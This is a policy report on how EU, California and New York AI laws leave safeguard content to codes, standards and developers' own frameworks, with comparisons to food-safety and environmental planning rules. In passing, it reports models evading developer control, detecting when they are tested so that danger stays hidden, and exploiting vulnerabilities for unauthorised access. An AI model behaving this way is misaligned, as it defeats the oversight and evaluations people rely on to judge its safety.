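# How AI statutes delegate safeguard content to codes, standards and developer frameworks

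## What is the readiness problem, and which laws leave safeguards to others?

The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require developers of the most capable AI models to manage the severe risks those models pose. None of these laws lists the safeguards a developer must use. A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting who can use it, and protecting against theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

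The main European provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" but names no particular mitigation. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a document describing their approach to "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks". New York's law uses the same phrase. All three laws state a duty and leave its content to another body or document, a choice called delegation. Because safeguards take time to prepare, it matters when that body or document supplies the content.

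### The three laws

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers many kinds of AI. Its rules on severe risk apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, could not enforce the rules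 until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it the previous September, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European one. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting their affiliates. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage from a single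 incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law much closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's computing power and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write implementing rules. Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

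### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The EU AI Act's term, "systemic risk", is wider. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

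The two states set a numerical floor. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
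- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some harms of that size. A developer does not have to count the risk from information already public in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, or from software combinations in which the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

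These definitions affect which safeguards a developer has to prepare. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists four risks that developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The state laws have rough counterparts for all but manipulation, and harm that builds up over thousands of small cases would not meet their single-incident test anyway. The overlap on cyberattacks is also only partial, because the cyberattack part of the states' definition requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge throughout therefore seems to fall outside it.

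### The readiness problem

A developer is ready for a dangerous capability if the right safeguard already works when the capability arrives. If a model might soon be able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, someone first has to specify the safeguard: which requests the model should refuse, which users (vaccine researchers, for instance) it should still help, and how often a determined attacker may get through before the safeguard counts as a failure. Engineers then build it, perhaps by training the model to refuse and adding filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers attack the result and compare its failure rate with the specified limit. Without that limit, they can still report a failure rate but have no agreed way to judge whether it is low enough.

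The readiness problem is the difficulty of finishing all this in time. It can be written as a condition:

**specification time + building time + testing time ≤ time until the capability arrives**

Suppose a safeguard needs 6 months to specify, 6 to build and 4 to test, and the developer expects the model to have the capability 12 months from the date that work starts. The safeguard would take 16 months, so for 4 months the model would have the capability while the safeguard was unfinished. The developer could avoid this gap by starting 4 months sooner or finding a quicker way to do the work, or it could keep the model out of use until month 16.

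The sum simplifies real projects. Builders can save time by starting on parts of a safeguard before the specification is complete, but they lose time when a failed test sends them back to work they thought they had finished. The right-hand side, the time until the capability appears, is also a forecast. If the capability in the example appears after 8 months, the gap doubles to 8 months; if it takes 20, the developer has 4 months to spare. Of the three regimes, only the European one includes a requirement for such a forecast. Developers who sign the Code of Practice must estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

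For some risks, safeguards need to be ready when a company first has a model with the relevant capability, which may be well before launch. A company can use a model internally for months before it sells access, and some of the harms in the state laws, such as a model evading its developer's control, do not depend on a public release. California's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

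Some of the relevant capabilities already exist. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Little or no time is left before safeguards against that kind of behaviour are needed.

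### Four places for the content of a safeguard

A law can determine who specifies the content of a safeguard. That content can appear in the statute itself, a state-of-the-art clause, a code or technical standard, or the developer's own framework.

When a statute specifies the safeguards itself, legislators must write them before the law takes effect and pass an amendment to change them, which is slow. About eighteen months separate the RAISE Act's passage from its effective date, and its drafters had no list of safeguards to agree on. The EU has come closer to naming measures, though for a different harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Its preamble includes data cleaning, refusal training and content filters among the measures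 a provider could use. But the list is illustrative, and the preamble makes alignment with the state of the art part of the test for a provider's measures, so much of the content still lies outside the statute.

A **state-of-the-art clause** is a legal duty to do whatever the most advanced relevant research and practice support at the time. Researchers and developers continuously supply the content of that duty through their work, rather than by drafting a legal text, and a regulator or court decides what it required when a case comes up. Article 55 contains a narrow clause of this kind, which requires developers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The separate duty to mitigate risks does not include those words, and the duty to protect a model against cyberattack requires an "adequate" level of protection.

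The EU's AI Act leaves safeguard details to a code of practice and harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice after the Act had become law, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the obligations it covers. Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Those who follow neither must satisfy the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

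A **developer's framework** is a document in which a company describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The company writes it itself and can start whenever it likes. The California and New York laws centre on this framework, which a large developer must write, publish, comply with and review at least once a year. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

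European law also relies on a company document, though less directly. The Act delegates to the Code, which requires each signatory to adopt its own framework. CSET points out that the developer decides in that framework how much risk is acceptable, although it must do so before it faces a decision about release. The Code therefore leaves one of the most important choices to the company.

### What delegation does to the timetable

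Delegation changes who specifies a safeguard and when they can start, but the safeguard still has to be built and tested. In the invented example, if the developer had finished its specification before the law passed, 10 months of building and testing would remain, and the safeguard would be ready 2 months before the capability. If the developer instead waited for a standards body that needed 3 months to convene and 6 months to draft, the same 10 months of work would follow, and the safeguard would be ready at 19 months, 7 months after the capability.

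In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so the state was delegating to existing documents and had some reason to expect an early start. But the legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. And a framework can exist for years without specifying any safeguard in enough detail for an engineer to build it.

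Europe has seen the slower case in another part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement. According to the Omnibus, the standards for those systems ran late, and the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months for systems in those areas. Under that approach, companies don't have to meet a duty before they have the guidance. It would help much less with the readiness problem, because postponing a legal duty does not postpone the capability.

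## Why do legislatures leave the content of safeguards to others?

Supporters of delegation argue that developers understand their own models better than lawmakers do, that the technology changes faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that a detailed rule written too early can lock in a poor practice. They think these problems outweigh the delays that delegation can cause. Critics object that delegation lets companies set the terms of their own regulation.

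### The case for delegation

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help California find a better approach. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out the following June. It took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Government would draw on the companies' expertise, and outsiders would check the companies' claims about safety.

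The history of the oil industry gave Bommasani and colleagues reasons for both halves of the slogan. Oil companies had documented the risks of climate change internally, yet they misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. Those who know most about a hazard may therefore be the wrong people to rely on for an account of it. Bommasani and colleagues did not assume that AI companies share the oil companies' motives, but they still wanted third-party evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They also wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish, so they were far from recommending that everything be left to the developers.

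SB 1047 shows how a fixed rule can become outdated. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, critics warned that the bill's threshold could become obsolete, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Within months of the veto, developers were greatly improving models by using more computing power to run them, not only to train them. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed with its R1 model that developers could now train a model to a given level of performance with less computing power.

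A statutory list of safeguards could become outdated in the same way. Rules about filtering a chatbot's answers, for example, would cover little of what an AI agent does while it operates a computer for hours. In *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology. Delegation solves only part of this problem, because the AI Act and both state laws still use training compute to help decide which models they cover, and those thresholds can become outdated as SB 1047's would have.

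Environmental law shows how a rule can lock in a poor practice. Regulators often required factories to install particular pollution controls. Factories that had paid for the equipment could come to depend on it and neglect process changes that would have reduced their use of toxic chemicals. A law that required a specific type of filter on every AI model might have a similar effect, since developers would have to maintain the filter even after researchers had found something better.

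But waiting can lock in poor practices too. Bommasani and colleagues point to the internet, where early technical decisions persisted after their risks became clear, and they argue for building safety in at the start. The worry about premature rules therefore supports delegation only if somebody else supplies good content early, because otherwise developers' practices become entrenched without any rules.

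### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide how much evidence to wait for. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave society unprepared, and it may then be too late to prevent the harm. In 2025, some experts thought that harms such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others looking at the same evidence thought they could arrive within months.

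Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because lawmakers can use the evidence companies disclose now to write better policy later. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* likewise describes the law as a bet that disclosure can build up the information future policy will need.

This is a sensible way to improve the next law, but it does less for a safeguard that a developer needs this year. Evidence has to accumulate and reach officials, and a legislature has to act on it, before anyone's duties change. Until then, the safeguard's content depends on the developer. The evidence can also change quickly. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their report in March 2025, and in the final version that June they judged that the evidence of models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks had grown since the draft.

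Legislatures can write some rules before an accident happens. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They count modelling, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and a legislature that accepted this view could justify some specific requirements now. The dilemma is strongest where experts disagree about which safeguard works, and weaker where they agree on the safeguard but not on when the danger will arise.

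### Means, results and plans

Before frontier AI, governments had already struggled in other fields to say exactly what companies should do. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes the means, a performance-based rule sets the result, and a management-based rule requires the company to plan. The AI examples in this table are invented.

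| Type of rule | Example for AI | What the regulator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Every developer must install a specified filter | Identify a means that works across companies |
| Performance-based | Attackers must succeed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts | Measure the result reliably |
| Management-based | Every developer must identify severe risks, plan how to reduce them and follow the plan | Judge the plan and check that the company follows it |

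Food safety shows how a management-based rule works. Since the late 1990s, US meat and poultry processors have had to follow Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A company lists what could contaminate its food at each stage of processing. It then identifies the steps where it can control those hazards, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature. It must monitor the limits, correct any failure and keep records for government inspectors. The government requires this process but lets the company choose the limits and the equipment.

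California, New York and the European Code of Practice all call for developer frameworks in which the company identifies the danger, decides at what point it needs to act and writes down what it will do.

Coglianese and Lazer expect planning rules to be most useful when government finds it hard or expensive to measure the harm, and when companies differ too much from one another, or change too quickly, for one prescribed technology to suit them all. If government could easily measure the harm, it could set a limit on it and let companies decide how to meet that limit. Government must also understand its goal well enough to say what a good plan contains, and it must have the means to enforce the rule.

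### How well frontier AI fits

Frontier AI meets the condition about measurement. A regulator cannot judge a safeguard against mass-casualty attacks by counting the attacks, because even one would be a disaster. Chemical plants pose the same difficulty, because major accidents are rare and no laboratory test can establish that a plant handles its chemicals safely. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. That system would help most with frequent harms such as fraud, and much less with catastrophes that have not happened.

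Regulators could measure a proxy for the harm, such as how often testers get past a model's refusals. But Bommasani and colleagues described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025 and cited evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a dangerous model could look safe. A partial measure can still be useful alongside a plan. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paired its planning rule for meat with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, although it considered testing inadequate as the main form of regulation.

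AI development only partly meets the condition about variety. The planning rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered thousands of dissimilar sites. A US rule on chemical accidents applied to more than 25,000 facilities, from petroleum plants to public wastewater works. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they use broadly similar methods. A fixed technical rule is unattractive because those methods change quickly.

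The small number of companies also weakens one practical reason for leaving plans unexamined. A regulator with thousands of sites can't review every plan before a company uses it, but one with a few developers might be able to. When Coglianese and Lazer were writing, Canada approved fish processors' food safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had fewer resources for the job, checked them afterwards. A legislature could therefore let AI developers write their own plans and still require a public official to approve each one.

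Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company can usually find out how to prevent a harm more cheaply than government can, and this is the assumption behind the theory that fits frontier AI least well. It is probably still true of AI developers, who have the models, the computing power and much of the expertise. But while a food processor looking for a way to control bacteria will usually find a known remedy, an AI developer looking for a way to stop a highly capable model evading human control may find that nobody has a reliable one. A planning duty can make the developer search, perhaps earlier than it otherwise would, but it does not guarantee that the search succeeds in time.

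### The incentive to write a weak plan

A company that writes its own rule can save money by writing a weak one. Coglianese and Lazer describe this incentive in a simple model with two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan.

Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs the company more than it brings in. Let P1 be the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 the expected penalty for making a plan and then ignoring it. An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Once the company has a plan, it has a financial reason to carry it out if:

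**M > −P2**

Before it plans, the company doesn't know M and has to rely on its expected value, E(M). It has a financial reason to plan if:

**E(M) − C > −P1**

Some AI safeguards may pass the first test without any penalty. Protecting a model's weights from theft also protects one of the company's most valuable assets, so M may be positive. A safeguard that delays a launch or makes the model refuse paying customers is more likely to lose money. Suppose it has a net cost of $20 million, and the fine for omitting it is $50 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the developer faces an expected penalty of $5 million, so ignoring the plan is cheaper. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 40%, or increase the fine, to make compliance cheaper.

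Penalising companies only for breaking their plans can make matters worse by discouraging them from investigating. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company with a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million, which makes the search worth $100,000 on average. If the search also has a 10% chance of uncovering a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would then force the company to spend $2 million on it, the average value falls to minus $100,000 and the company would rather not search. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a test for dangerous capabilities might oblige it to postpone a product. A law that enforces companies' plans therefore also needs to specify what companies must investigate and how much the plans must contain.

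Bank regulation has the same conflict of interest. Basel II, a set of international banking rules agreed in 2004, let approved banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. A lower estimate generally let a bank hold less capital against losses. An AI developer has a comparable reason to underestimate a model's danger if a higher estimate would trigger more safeguards. Bank supervisors can at least compare the estimates with later defaults, but regulators have no such record for catastrophic AI risks.

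Defenders of delegation reply that companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputations. They add that public frameworks let outsiders compare companies' promises, and that whistleblowers can report a plan that managers know to be inadequate. They also argue that companies would still have influence if legislatures wrote the rules themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

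These replies are reasonable, but most depend on someone outside the company being able to recognise a weak plan. A company's concern for its reputation is an unreliable substitute for that scrutiny. Food companies don't want to make their customers ill, yet Coglianese and Lazer argue that they still underinvest in safety, partly because investigators struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant. If an attacker used several AI models, it would be similarly hard to trace the harm to one of them.

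### Plans that exist only on paper

A company can also comply by producing a document that changes little. This was easy in the early years of HACCP, when the FDA inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of these inspections, that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

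The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but its results were hardly better. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of the total, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the company had not fully analysed its hazards. The resident inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas.

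A five-year backlog would make AI plans almost useless in preparing for new capabilities. Even a much shorter one could leave regulators studying safeguards for a model the company had already replaced. Supervising far fewer companies would help, but only if the regulator could hire people who understand the models.

The law can make it harder for companies to comply only on paper by requiring records, allowing surprise inspections, protecting whistleblowers and putting officials in contact with a company while it is still planning. But more detailed requirements reduce the flexibility that was the reason for delegating. Coglianese and Lazer describe this as a tension regulators have to manage, because vague criteria are hard to enforce fairly and very specific ones turn a planning rule back into a prescriptive one. California faces the same choice. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state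 still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

### What earlier planning rules achieved

A rule may still help when compliance is poor, since even a flawed plan may improve on what a company did before. The USDA sampled meat before and after it introduced HACCP and found that *Salmonella* prevalence fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses caused by seven bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

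Massachusetts tried a lighter planning rule for pollution. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they used them and plan reductions, but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state's companies used 41% less of the chemicals in 1999 than in 1990, and toxic emissions fell by 87%, more than the national average. Massachusetts partly credited the law, but many other New England states also beat the national average without comparable planning laws.

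Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that planning rules had improved safety practices in the chemical industry, where damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. The decline is hard to interpret because the first of the two federal rules did not appear until 1992, halfway through the period, and the second followed in 1996.

As Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, none of these comparisons controls for other causes, so the comparisons support only the claim that planning rules can help. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* similarly concludes that such strategies can produce good results, but not results large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

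The food safety results carry over to AI only in part. Meat inspectors could test for *Salmonella* and learn within a few years whether contamination had fallen, but AI regulators have no comparable way to measure whether the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. The Massachusetts law relied on companies finding changes that made economic sense, such as buying fewer chemicals. That approach may work for protecting model weights, but it is a poor guide to safeguards that delay or restrict a product. Chemical accidents are the closest match in the type of risk, but the evidence on them is the weakest. Chemical companies also usually work with substances whose dangers are known, whereas AI developers may have to discover what a new model can do.

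### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even an honest and competent company may choose a level of risk that the public would reject. Deciding how often a safeguard may fail is partly technical, but it also means deciding how much danger other people should bear for the sake of a useful product. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that management-based regulation moves policy decisions from government to private parties.

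Some proposals would take this delegation further. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This could bring in expertise that government lacks. But private certifiers have an incentive to please the companies that pay them, a problem Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

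The usual answer is that government can delegate the work and keep the final say. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes government as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether they do it adequately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* applies a similar principle to AI. Private assurers could gradually take over much of the checking, but only with government approval, and government would always keep the authority to act if they failed. Brookings' *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance* would keep more of the content under public control, because it proposes licensing frontier models based on independent audits against standards set by a neutral technical agency.

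That authority is of little use unless officials know enough to use it, and AI companies want to hire the people who have the relevant knowledge. Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study of how to put the report's ideas into practice, now works at Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the 2026 study, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, instead went into government, joining California's Office of Emergency Services.

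## What does the EU AI Act require, and what does its Code of Practice add?

The AI Act deals with severe risks from general-purpose models in one short article. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice has a long Safety and Security chapter on how to carry out these duties. The chapter specifies what a company must write down and when, but lets the company choose most of its safeguards.

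### The four duties in Article 55

The duty to evaluate has the most demanding wording. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These requirements concern only the quality of the tests, so a provider could run the best tests available, find that its model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and still have met this duty in full.

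The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks governs what the provider must do about that finding, but the Act doesn't say how far a provider must reduce a risk, how reliable a safeguard must be or when it must be ready. On a strict reading, a provider that leaves any systemic risk in place breaks the law, which would rule out almost every advanced model, since no known safeguard stops all misuse. On a lenient reading, any real reduction is enough, and the duty requires very little. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, suggests something in between. It says a code's measures for managing systemic risk should be "proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability, which helps but still doesn't give engineers a specific target.

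The mitigation duty expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which matters for harms that could happen inside the company before launch. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that a model it keeps for internal research is outside the Act until it decides to sell it. The Code is broader. Companies that sign it agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, and their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using as well as those they sell.

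The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. These reports come after a safeguard has failed, but they can improve the next one. The Code's preamble notes that a company may have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time it learns of an incident, so it must start keeping records beforehand. The Code also tells companies to look beyond their own records, to police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

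The security duty requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is vague, but it lets a regulator argue that a developer's protection falls short. Protection that would stop an amateur might be inadequate for a model that foreign intelligence services want to steal. The mitigation duty has no equivalent word, although it covers refusal training, filters and most other safeguards against misuse.

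### The Code's legal status

Until there is a harmonised standard for these duties, a provider can rely on the Code or show by other adequate means that it complies. The Code carries less legal weight than a standard would, because only a harmonised standard creates a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025 that following the Code would also create one, but the preamble to the 2026 amendments, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that codes of practice do not. A signatory that keeps to the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could still conclude that it has broken the Act.

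The Omnibus also changed how a code gains official recognition. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union". The new text from the European Parliament and Council, in force since 27 July 2026, makes the Commission responsible for the assessment, requires it to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and removes its power to approve codes. According to the preamble, formal approval wasn't strictly necessary for documents with such limited legal effect.

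The amendment left two drafting slips. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes line by line, shows that Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code even though the approval procedure no longer exists. The preamble says that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU, presumably instead of Article 55(2). A court would probably overlook both slips. More importantly, the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, so following it remains voluntary.

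*Article 56*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If a code could not be finalised by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission "may provide" common rules instead through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts with a committee of member-state representatives.

The fallback would have been a poor way to get safeguards ready, because the Commission could act but didn't have to, and 2 August was also the day the duties began to apply. If the Code had failed at the last moment, providers would probably have had to comply with Article 55 for some time without a code or common rules to follow. The fallback may have been more useful as a threat, because companies that disliked parts of the Code had reason to fear that the Commission's rules would be worse.

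### From a missed deadline to publication

The AI Office began the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. They worked through three rounds of consultation that involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. Nine of the experts wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

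The Code was published on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late. This left providers 23 days before their duties began, instead of the three months the Act's timetable would have given them. The Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties applied, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Few companies could specify, build and test a major safeguard in that time, though the published drafts had given them some warning.

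The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the whole Code into practice, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example. For a year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet finished as acting in good faith. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as an informal grace period, granted while companies were pressing for a two-year pause in enforcement. Until fines became possible in August 2026, a provider with an unfinished safeguard faced little legal risk.

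### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are much smaller. The safety chapter matters only to signatories with systemic-risk models, and its drafters assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

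xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Before the companies signed, Gil Gasiola thought it unclear whether the Commission would let a provider sign only part of the Code. The Commission accepted xAI's choice, although Article 56 expressly provides only for the reverse case, in which a provider without a systemic-risk model limits itself to the general duties.

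Meta refused to sign the Code at all, announcing its decision on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat, of the French law firm UGGC Avocats. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories either. A company that does not sign still has the same duties under Article 55, while signatories can expect supervision to focus on whether they follow the Code. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure everyone applies the Code consistently.

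The Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. That is legally correct, but it understates what the Code adds, because companies that sign it promise to produce risk tiers, forecasts and frameworks, none of which Article 55 mentions.

### Creating, implementing and updating a framework

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with the company's own Safety and Security Framework. Measure 1.1 lists what the document must contain:

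- the points during a model's development and use at which the company will run extra tests, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the company's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers;
- a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed with a model, and how;
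- who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and how the company will update the framework.

A risk tier is a level of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might define one tier as helping a skilled hacker work faster and the next as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one tier for each risk must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must define tiers for the four risks they all have to assess, which include weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

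The company has to finish the framework fairly early. Under the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the conditions for the systemic-risk category or learning that it will meet them. The Code allows four more weeks to confirm the framework, but the company must confirm it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Companies usually plan the computing power for a training run in advance, so the six weeks could expire long before a model is ready to launch. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

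Measure 1.2 covers how a signatory puts the framework into practice. The signatory runs light tests at points it has chosen, such as after a set period, after a certain amount of training or before it gives the model new tools. These tests can be automated. It also monitors the model after release, takes account of serious incidents and adjusts its safeguards in response. More frequent tests give earlier warning. A company that checks for a dangerous capability every month during training will normally learn of it within a month of its appearance, while one that checks only at the end may discover that it needs safeguards when it is already preparing to launch.

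Before the model goes on the market, the signatory must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. A separate rule governs whether it may proceed in the meantime.

Measure 1.3 requires a company to keep its framework up to date. The company must review it every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, which could be a serious incident, a near miss or a safeguard that has become less effective. In the review, the company must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. It must also record and explain any breaches of its own framework. If it finds that future breaches are likely, it must plan how to prevent them.

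### Safeguards against misuse and theft

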